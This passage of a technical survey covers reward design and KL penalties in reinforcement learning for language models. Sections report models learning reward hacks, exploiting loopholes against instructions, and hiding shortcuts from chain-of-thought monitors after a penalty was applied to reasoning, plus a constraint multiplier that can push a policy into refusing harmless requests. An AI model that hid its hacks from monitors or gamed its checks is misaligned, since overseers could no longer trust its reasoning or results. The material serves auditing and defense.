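Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for rollout $i$. The method then whitens these sums across the batch, because otherwise the advantages grow with the number of rewards $K$ (in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ if the rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted). Without this step, some runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies the method to molecule design, also found the step important for stable training.

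NVIDIA's *GDPO* also trained models on mathematics with automatic checks for accuracy and length. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3 percent for a 1.5B model and 2.3 percent for a 4B model, and more responses stayed short. In one GRPO run, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while it kept rising with GDPO.

The team attributes the gains to information that GRPO loses by summing the rewards before normalizing them. With two right-or-wrong rewards and two rollouts in a group, a rollout that beats the other on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that wins on one and ties on the other. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish rollouts with the same weighted total. This is not necessarily a flaw, because if the weights express how much the engineer values each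 quality, rollouts with equal totals should count equally.

Normalizing each reward before adding them also doesn't always recover the difference between rollouts. *GDPO* gives an example with three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and states that their advantages are not zero. But the two sets of normalized scores are opposites, so they cancel when the rewards have equal weights. For tool calling at least, a simpler explanation of the improvement is that normalizing first corrects the rewards' unequal scales.

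Normalizing each reward separately has problems too. As with a single reward, it enlarges tiny differences between a reward model's nearly tied scores, so learned rewards still need a fixed scale. It also ignores correlations between rewards, and *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other in the sum. Suppose three normalized rewards have equal weights. Two have a correlation of 0.8 because both favor long answers, and the third is independent of them. Their covariances with the sum are 1.8, 1.8 and 1, so the third has 22 percent of the influence instead of 33. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also proposes a normalization that accounts for correlation.

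Once every rollout in a group earns the full format reward, subtracting the group's mean removes that reward from the advantages. This weakens a common concern, raised in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026), that a format reward can reach its maximum early, dominate the total and dilute the accuracy reward. The format reward does still dominate a plot of the total, so it is useful to plot each reward separately.

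### Gates

Weights also fail when one goal is much easier than another. Brevity, for example, is easier to learn than correctness, because a policy can shorten its answer to any problem, whether or not it can solve it. In the *GDPO* experiments, the model often maximized the easier reward regardless of the weights, sometimes even when the harder reward had a much larger weight.

A gate gives the policy the easier reward $r_k$ only if the harder reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$. With one point each for correctness and brevity, a plain sum gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. If brevity counts only when the answer is correct, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. Models that the NVIDIA team trained with a gate did better on the prioritized goal than models trained with a larger weight on it. With the gate in place,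 smaller adjustments to the weights also had more of the intended effect.

Because the gate rewards brevity only in correct responses, brevity contributes nothing to the update on hard prompts where all 16 rollouts are wrong. The correctness score also controls two rewards instead of one, so an incorrect response that passes the check receives both.

### Limits with learned multipliers

Often an engineer can say how many violations are acceptable but not how many points one violation should cost. The natural formulation is then a constraint: maximize the average reward $r$ while keeping the average of $c$ at or below a limit $d$, where $c$ is 1 for a response that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, and after each batch the software adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$:

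$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - d)\big)$$

The violation rate in the batch is $\bar c$, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a limit of 1 percent, a measured rate of 6 percent and $\eta = 2$, the penalty for a violation rises by 0.1. The penalty keeps rising while the rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weight on violations changes with the policy's behavior.

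The multiplier $\lambda$ tends to overshoot. It rises for as long as the rate is above the limit, so by the time the rate falls to the limit, the penalty may be high enough to make the policy refuse harmless requests. If the policy cannot reach the limit, $\lambda$ grows until the task reward has little effect. The limit also applies only to the average, so a rate of 1 percent could mean that the policy breaks the rule every time on 1 percent of prompts.

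Fixed penalties and multipliers act only on violations that the check detects. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that reward optimization can favor breaking a safety rule whenever this brings more expected reward after penalties. If a violation earns 1 point but incurs a 5-point penalty when detected, it raises expected reward as long as the monitor catches fewer than one in five violations. A learned multiplier can make this worse, because when the policy gets better at avoiding detection, the measured violation rate falls and the software lowers the penalty.

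### Separate stages

Training on one kind of task at a time avoids the need to put every reward on a common scale. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained first on a learned reward for human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They separated the stages partly because software can check a mathematical answer far faster than it can run a program against tests, so a mixed batch has to wait for the slowest check. Separate stages also let the team choose the length limit and other settings for each domain.

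Across all stages, the 8B model gained 17.9 points on ArenaHard, 5.9 on the 2024 AIME and 14.4 on a programming benchmark. The team evaluated the model after every stage and reports that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores and sometimes raised them. The 14B version also beat Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's own model built on the same base, by 11 points on the programming benchmark. But the two models differed in much more than the order of training, so this doesn't show that training in stages is better than mixing.

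A later training stage may not reward what an earlier one taught, so the model could lose it. A drop in a benchmark score would reveal the loss, but a change in tone would not.

### The goblins

A reward applied in only one setting can change a model's behavior in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit in ChatGPT to a reward meant for a single optional personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

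With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, particularly for users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. These figures alone do not show that the reward was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could produce some goblins without any training.

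OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. Because the tasks were the same, they could not explain a difference in score. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half.

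That percentage counts datasets, so it does not show how strong the preference was. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the word, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. To separate the two, an engineer could replace only "goblin" with an ordinary word and score both versions. The audit also started from two words that people had already noticed, so it could not have found a verbal tic that nobody knew about.

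Even a weak preference can have a large effect because it acts at every update. If training raises the odds of a word by half a percent per step, the odds will be about 147 times higher after 1,000 steps.

OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt to find out why they also appeared without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, which is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of response. A matching run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI does not describe one.

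The habit also spread through fine-tuning data. Rewarding responses that contained the tic made it more common in rollouts, and some of those rollouts went into the data for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. The data probably contributed, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have affected it directly.

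Open models had already picked up habits from shared data in a similar way. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024) describes preference datasets in which GPT-4 chose the better response. GPT-4 tended to favor long answers in its own style, and models trained on its choices became chattier.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the model's prompt in Codex.

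### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, or shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

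Over the run, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61 percent drop would then come from the model writing less about each hack rather than from fewer hacks.

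A small example shows how the penalty can produce this. Four rollouts attempt a programming task in which passing the tests earns 1 point and a visible shortcut costs 1:

- an honest solution that passes scores 1;
- an honest attempt that fails scores 0;
- a shortcut that the reasoning discusses scores 1 − 1 = 0;
- a shortcut that the reasoning leaves out scores 1.

The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the update reinforces the silent shortcut as strongly as the honest solution.

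Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though this is only one comparison.

Other companies have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misbehavior, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that around 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview were affected. Showing the reasoning to the grader may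 have little effect if the grader does not penalize what the model reveals there.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training on outputs alone can still change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize to safe-looking reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, and the update then reinforces both.

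### How to audit a reward

An audit can begin before training with a list of what each grader receives: the final answer, the reasoning, the system prompt, the tool outputs. OpenAI found its accidental grading with an automated system that checks what graders receive, and such a scan costs much less than retraining a model.

Next, the engineer samples many responses to each prompt and, for each reward separately, compares the high-scoring responses with the low-scoring ones. The comparison should cover words, length, formatting and tone, including features that nobody suspects of affecting the score. Testing 20,000 words at the usual 5 percent significance level would flag about 1,000 by chance, so the engineer has to confirm the candidates on new prompts. The engineer can then edit a single feature of a response and score it again to see whether the reward depends on that feature or on something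 that accompanies it.

Scores on fixed responses don't show what the policy will learn, so short training runs have to test each signal alone and in combination. Changes that look harmless individually can do damage together, as may have happened when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training. Testing all 31 combinations of five signals takes a lot of compute, but eleven runs can cover each signal alone, all five together, and all five with one left out. The KL penalty belongs in these tests too. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes and told them not to exploit these. In both of the runs it compared, the model learned to exploit them anyway, but its written reasoning matched its behavior only in the run without a KL penalty. Two runs can't establish a general rule, but they show that a penalty meant to limit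 drift can change what a monitor sees.

Finally, the engineer has to check for side effects where the reward did not apply. For the Nerdy reward, this means running the same prompts without the Nerdy system prompt at several points in training and comparing the responses with the starting model's. For a penalty on shortcuts, it means inspecting the solutions as well as the reasoning. The engineer also has to check rollouts before using them as fine-tuning data, because the next model may learn a habit from them even after the reward that caused it is gone.

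## Keeping the model close to its starting point

A policy that drifts too far from its starting point can lose abilities and produce text that its reward model can't score reliably. This happened in two of the 1B summarization runs by Huang and colleagues. The policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the fine-tuned model and earned higher rewards, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. In one sample, the words ran together, as in "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated".

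A KL penalty was active in both runs. With $\beta = 0.05$, it subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than that while the text got worse. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 percent of the time. The other 1B runs used the same settings with different random seeds and did not fail this way, so a $\beta$ that works with one seed may not work with another.

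### Measuring over-optimization

Measuring how quality changes with drift takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with two methods, PPO (mostly without a KL penalty) and best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score. They scored the results with the gold model.

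In every case the gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial gold score to zero. The curves then fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A policy that drifts to about 7.4 times the best KL divergence has therefore lost everything it gained. (The PPO formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

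The best-of-$n$ formula, fitted on values of $n$ up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$ (a divergence of about 10).

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same ones four times brought none. A 6B policy gained less from training than the 1.2B policy because it started better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

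KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing algorithms. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, and its gold score peaked higher. We can therefore infer little about one method's safe KL limit from another's.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty only made the policy stop drifting sooner, which an engineer could also achieve by ending the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, widening the gap between measured and real quality. This result is awkward for common practice, but the team warns that it may be sensitive to the training settings.

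Gao and colleagues suspect that the gold score falls because the policy reaches text outside the proxy's training data, where features such as length no longer indicate quality. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score would not explain the fall. A fixed share of each gain in the proxy score would be noise, but the gold score would keep rising.

This suggests retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy moves. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and distances add, covering the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. The team derived this from the formula but did not test it.

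The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. It labels without noise, and it has the same architecture as the proxies, so their errors may be related. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The PPO formula also fitted these methods' results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

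### What β controls

Multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ gives the objective

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

Scaling the whole objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by $c$ is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $c$. A published $\beta$ is therefore of little use without the spread of the rewards.

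Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one scores 1 point higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the rarer response by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the rarer response has a probability of 0.23 and the KL divergence is 0.07. At $\beta = 0.1$, its probability is 0.9996 and the divergence is 2.3. Multiplying the rewards by 10 with $\beta$ still at 1 has the same effect.

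A small $\beta$ also magnifies errors in the reward, which may go unnoticed beforehand. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward combines quality with a spurious feature, which gives the rare, worst response the highest reward. The reward still ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks sound on ordinary samples. But as $\beta$ shrinks, the policy concentrates on the rare response, and average quality falls from 0.74 towards 0.4.

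The equivalence does not hold for GRPO in its usual form, which divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation $s$, so rescaling the rewards has no effect. Relative to the raw rewards, the effective penalty coefficient is $\beta s$, which varies from prompt to prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight rollouts, it is $0.5\beta$ when four rollouts are correct and $0.33\beta$ when only one is.

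With a fixed $\beta$, the final amount of drift depends on the reward model and on chance. To control it, Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch by at most 2 percent, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. This makes runs easier to compare, but it also removes a warning sign. When the reward pushes the policy strongly away from the starting model, $\beta$ rises while the divergence stays near its target, so both need to be plotted.

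### Errors too large for a KL penalty

A penalty on drift protects against reward errors only if exploiting them requires a lot of drift. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that this condition can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The reward is then heavy-tailed too, so for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. That policy may be no better than the reference model in true quality.

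Suppose the reference model's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that scores above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 1 point of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.006. Producing scores above a million once in a million responses gains as much with a divergence of 0.000013. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, producing scores above 1,000 once in a thousand responses would require a divergence of about 1, and targeting higher scores for the same gain would not reduce it.

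The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training, reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may still improve true quality. The two failed summarizers drifted far, which fits that pattern. A heavy-tail failure would instead produce a few enormous scores with a small KL divergence.

The evidence on actual reward models is also fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored random token sequences with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and scored text from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The distributions looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with the highest possible reward. Llama would almost never write the best one they found, so using it for 1 percent of responses would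 have produced a divergence of 13 while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its tests of a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, required artificially created heavy tails.

Bounded rewards rule out the problem because they cannot have a heavy tail. Examples include an automatic check that returns 0 or 1 and a learned score passed through a sigmoid. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also helps because it caps the advantages.

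A policy can still exploit a reward model with light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering $\beta$ can raise true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed, but their proof requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they acknowledge seems to be false in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on those answers, and a policy can exploit this without any extreme scores.

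A different measure of drift could penalize rare, extreme responses more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) discusses one candidate, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, without taking a logarithm, and subtracts 1. The policy that scored above 1,000 once in a thousand responses had a KL divergence of 0.006, but its chi-squared divergence is about 1.

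### Penalizing drift in the reward or in the loss

The exact divergence is a sum over all possible responses, so the software estimates it from sampled tokens. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a token, the common estimates are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

$K_1$ follows directly from the definition. Its average is correct, but it is noisy. When a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, $K_1$ is 0.22, and when it has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, $K_1$ is −0.22. $K_3$, the estimate used in GRPO, is 0.023 in the first case and 0.027 in the second. It is never negative, and it has the same average as $K_1$ because $u$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples. $K_2$ is also never negative, but its average is only approximately correct.

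An estimate of the KL divergence can have the right average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. The correct gradient of the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. PPO implementations usually subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, which the policy gradient multiplies by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. With $K_1$, this gives exactly the correct gradient. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, which ignores how changing the weights changes which responses the policy samples.

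In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried $K_1$ and $K_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with automatically checked answers, using fresh rollouts for every update.

| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $K_1$ | reward | correct | stable |
| $K_1$ | loss | zero | often unstable |
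| $K_3$ | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | loss | that of a different divergence | stable |

In the loss, $K_1$ contributes only noise, because its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. Even a large $\beta$ therefore does not penalize drift.

When $K_3$ is used in the loss, its gradient multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by $1-u$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, but the correct factor is $-\log u$. For a token that has become 100 times more probable than in the reference model, the factor is 0.99 instead of 4.6, and for one that has become 100 times less probable, it is −99 instead of −4.6. The penalty therefore does little to reduce the probability of tokens the policy now favors, but strongly raises that of any sampled token the policy has made much less likely. Shah and colleagues point out that, on average, this gradient is that of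 the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, at each token.

$K_3$ is worse when used in the reward. A sampled token that has become 100 times less probable than under the reference model incurs a penalty of 94, so the update makes it even less probable and pushes the policy further from the reference model. This probably contributed to the collapses, which Shah and colleagues attribute to high bias and variance.

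The team compared the two stable configurations at $\beta = 0.05$ and found that $K_1$ in the reward did better. For Qwen, the relative gain averaged 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences, so the gain was not always larger on unfamiliar subjects. The same $\beta$ may not restrain the policy equally in both configurations. Since lower values gave higher scores in both, part of the gap could come from a difference in how strongly the policy was restrained.

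Moving the penalty into the reward takes little work, and Verma recommends it until software libraries correct the version in the loss. Verma also advises recording the estimator and its position for every run. Another fix keeps the penalty in the loss but uses the gradient of $K_2$. This gradient, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, is the correct form for fresh samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines it with the value of $K_3$. When computed one token at a time, however, this gradient omits each token's effect on how far the rest of the response will drift, an effect that $K_1$ in the reward includes.

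### Preserving abilities outside the training prompts

A KL penalty restrains the policy only on the prompts used in training. If these are requests from users, nothing directly stops the policy from getting worse at, say, translation. Ouyang and colleagues saw such losses with InstructGPT, whose scores fell on public benchmarks for reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, they added the ordinary pretraining objective to the reinforcement learning objective:

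$$J_{\text{mixed}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a text from the pretraining data, and $\gamma$, which was set to 27.8, weights the new term. The software computed one gradient from rollouts and another from pretraining text, then applied their weighted sum. This greatly reduced the performance losses without making labelers like the responses less. Raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not fully reverse those losses. This is good evidence that the two methods have different effects, though it comes from GPT-3 models trained with a learned reward.

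The penalty can also be too restrictive in a long training run, when the starting model is no longer a sensible standard. Some teams therefore replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but no longer limits how far it can get from the starting model. If training reached the optimum between replacements, $k$ rounds would multiply the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ $k$ times, equivalent to training once with $\beta/k$. In the earlier example with two responses, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ would raise the probability of the rarer one to 0.9996.

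Resetting the reference model suits training in which a reliable automatic check provides the reward. If the reward is learned, resetting the reference model without also retraining the reward model removes the limit that was supposed to keep the policy on familiar text.

### Whether to keep the penalty

Some teams drop the penalty when they train with verifiable rewards. They have no reward model that could become unreliable as the text changes, and they want the policy to develop long chains of reasoning that the starting model would rarely produce. According to recent work cited by Dymetman, the penalty is unnecessarily conservative for this purpose. Shah and colleagues also found that weaker penalties gave better results when every update used fresh rollouts.

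The strongest evidence for keeping the penalty comes from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics, starting from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. To test the penalty, the team trained a smaller, 104-billion-parameter version both with and without it. Without the penalty, the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software increasingly diverged, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the reward crashed. With it, none of these problems occurred.

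The main run used a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. So small a penalty barely affects the optimal policy, since a 1-point difference in reward still outweighs almost any drift. Its benefit must have come from stabilizing training. The setup was prone to instability because each batch of rollouts was reused for many updates, and the algorithm deliberately amplified improbable tokens, for which small numerical differences matter most.

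Even this model did not need the penalty permanently. After the first stage, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the original base model on shortened versions of the trained model's correct solutions, which reduced the numerical gap. In a second stage, they continued reinforcement learning without the penalty and averaged the loss per response instead of summing it over all tokens. The model scored 84.2 percent on the 2026 AIME after the first stage, 88.1 after fine-tuning and 92.5 after the second stage.

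Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on rollouts from older versions of the policy. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics, some runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss stayed stable. So with verifiable rewards, the penalty seems useful mainly as protection against stale or mismatched data. The section on off-policy training covers more direct remedies.

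The argument for a penalty should be stronger with learned rewards, but the most detailed recent experiments do not isolate the penalty's effect. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues recommend three remedies when training on a reward model collapses early: a KL penalty, averaging the loss per response, and reward shaping. The shaping standardizes the rewards within each group and squeezes them into the range −1 to 1. They report that these remedies extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. The table shows the best model from each run before it collapsed or ended.

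| Reward model | β | Loss averaged per | Reward shaping | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 0.001 | token | no | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | 0.001 | response | no | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | 0.001 | response | yes | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | 0.001 | response | yes | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
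| 72B | 0 | token | no | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

All three runs with the 7B reward model had the same KL penalty, so the improvement from 350 to 950 steps came from the other two changes. The first row shows that a penalty of this size did not prevent an early collapse. Shaping slightly lowered the style-corrected score, so some of its gain on ArenaHard probably came from style.

With the 72B reward model, the run without any of the three remedies did slightly better on all three measures. This shows that a policy can train successfully on a learned reward without a KL penalty, at least for several hundred steps. Removing the penalty may not have caused the improvement, because the averaging and the shaping changed too. The size of the reward model can't explain the whole difference between the two groups of runs, since they started from different policies. The team's final recipe omits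 the penalty and runs for about 800 steps.

These results suggest that an engineer can start without a penalty when the reward is verifiable and the rollouts are fresh. A small penalty is worth adding if the rollouts are stale or the two sets of probabilities diverge. With a learned reward, it still makes sense to start with a penalty, particularly if the reward model is small. But the work of Gao and colleagues suggests that the penalty mainly delays over-optimization, so the engineer also has to save intermediate models and compare them using a judge that wasn't used in training.

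## Choosing prompts and sampling responses

The policy gradient is an average over responses that the policy samples, so training can reinforce a good response only if the policy samples it. Engineers influence which responses it samples through the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt, the sampling settings and the length limit.

### Groups with identical rewards

In GRPO, equal rewards make every advantage in a group zero, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward. With an automatic check that returns 1 or 0, this happens whenever all rollouts pass or all fail. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts is mixed with probability

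$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The table is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 95 percent of the time gives as few mixed groups as one it solves 5 percent of the time.

Reward model scores almost never tie exactly, so nearly every group produces a gradient, even when the differences are only noise. To filter out uninformative groups, an engineer has to check the spread of the raw scores before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

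Graded scores can also distinguish between responses that a check treats as equal. For the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi used a grader that compares the solutions within a group, so two programs that pass the same tests can receive different rewards. Grading took 12.7 percent of the larger model's reinforcement learning budget.

### How many successes a run needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a new action has to succeed before training picks it up. In its text puzzles, the player has a key and a hammer and must get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest. The key normally works 80 percent of the time, but in 5 percent of puzzles the rule has changed and only the hammer works. The player sees the same message after a failed key in both cases, so the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch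 to the hammer.

The team trained small models from scratch on 9 million scripted games and varied how often the games included a timely switch. They then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. In one set of 210 runs, 53 learned the switch for all nine test obstacles, 19 for some of them, and 138 for none. All 90 runs failed when the games had included the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions. Training made the switch rarer because it kept rewarding the key.

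The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins:

$$D = \sum_i n_i\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^G\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the starting model's chance of such a win in one attempt at problem $i$, and $n_i$ is how often the run presents that problem. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% at a $D$ of about 10, 50% at 35, and 90% at 80.

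The number of winning attempts predicted success less well. With 102,400 attempts per run, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. A run with groups of 256 covers only 400 problems, and about 20 of those have a changed rule, so it could have at most about 20 successful groups.

The count also predicted the effect of more training. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, close to the predicted 15.1. Splitting a budget into eight restarts reduced the number of successful seeds from 9 of 10 to 3 of 10.

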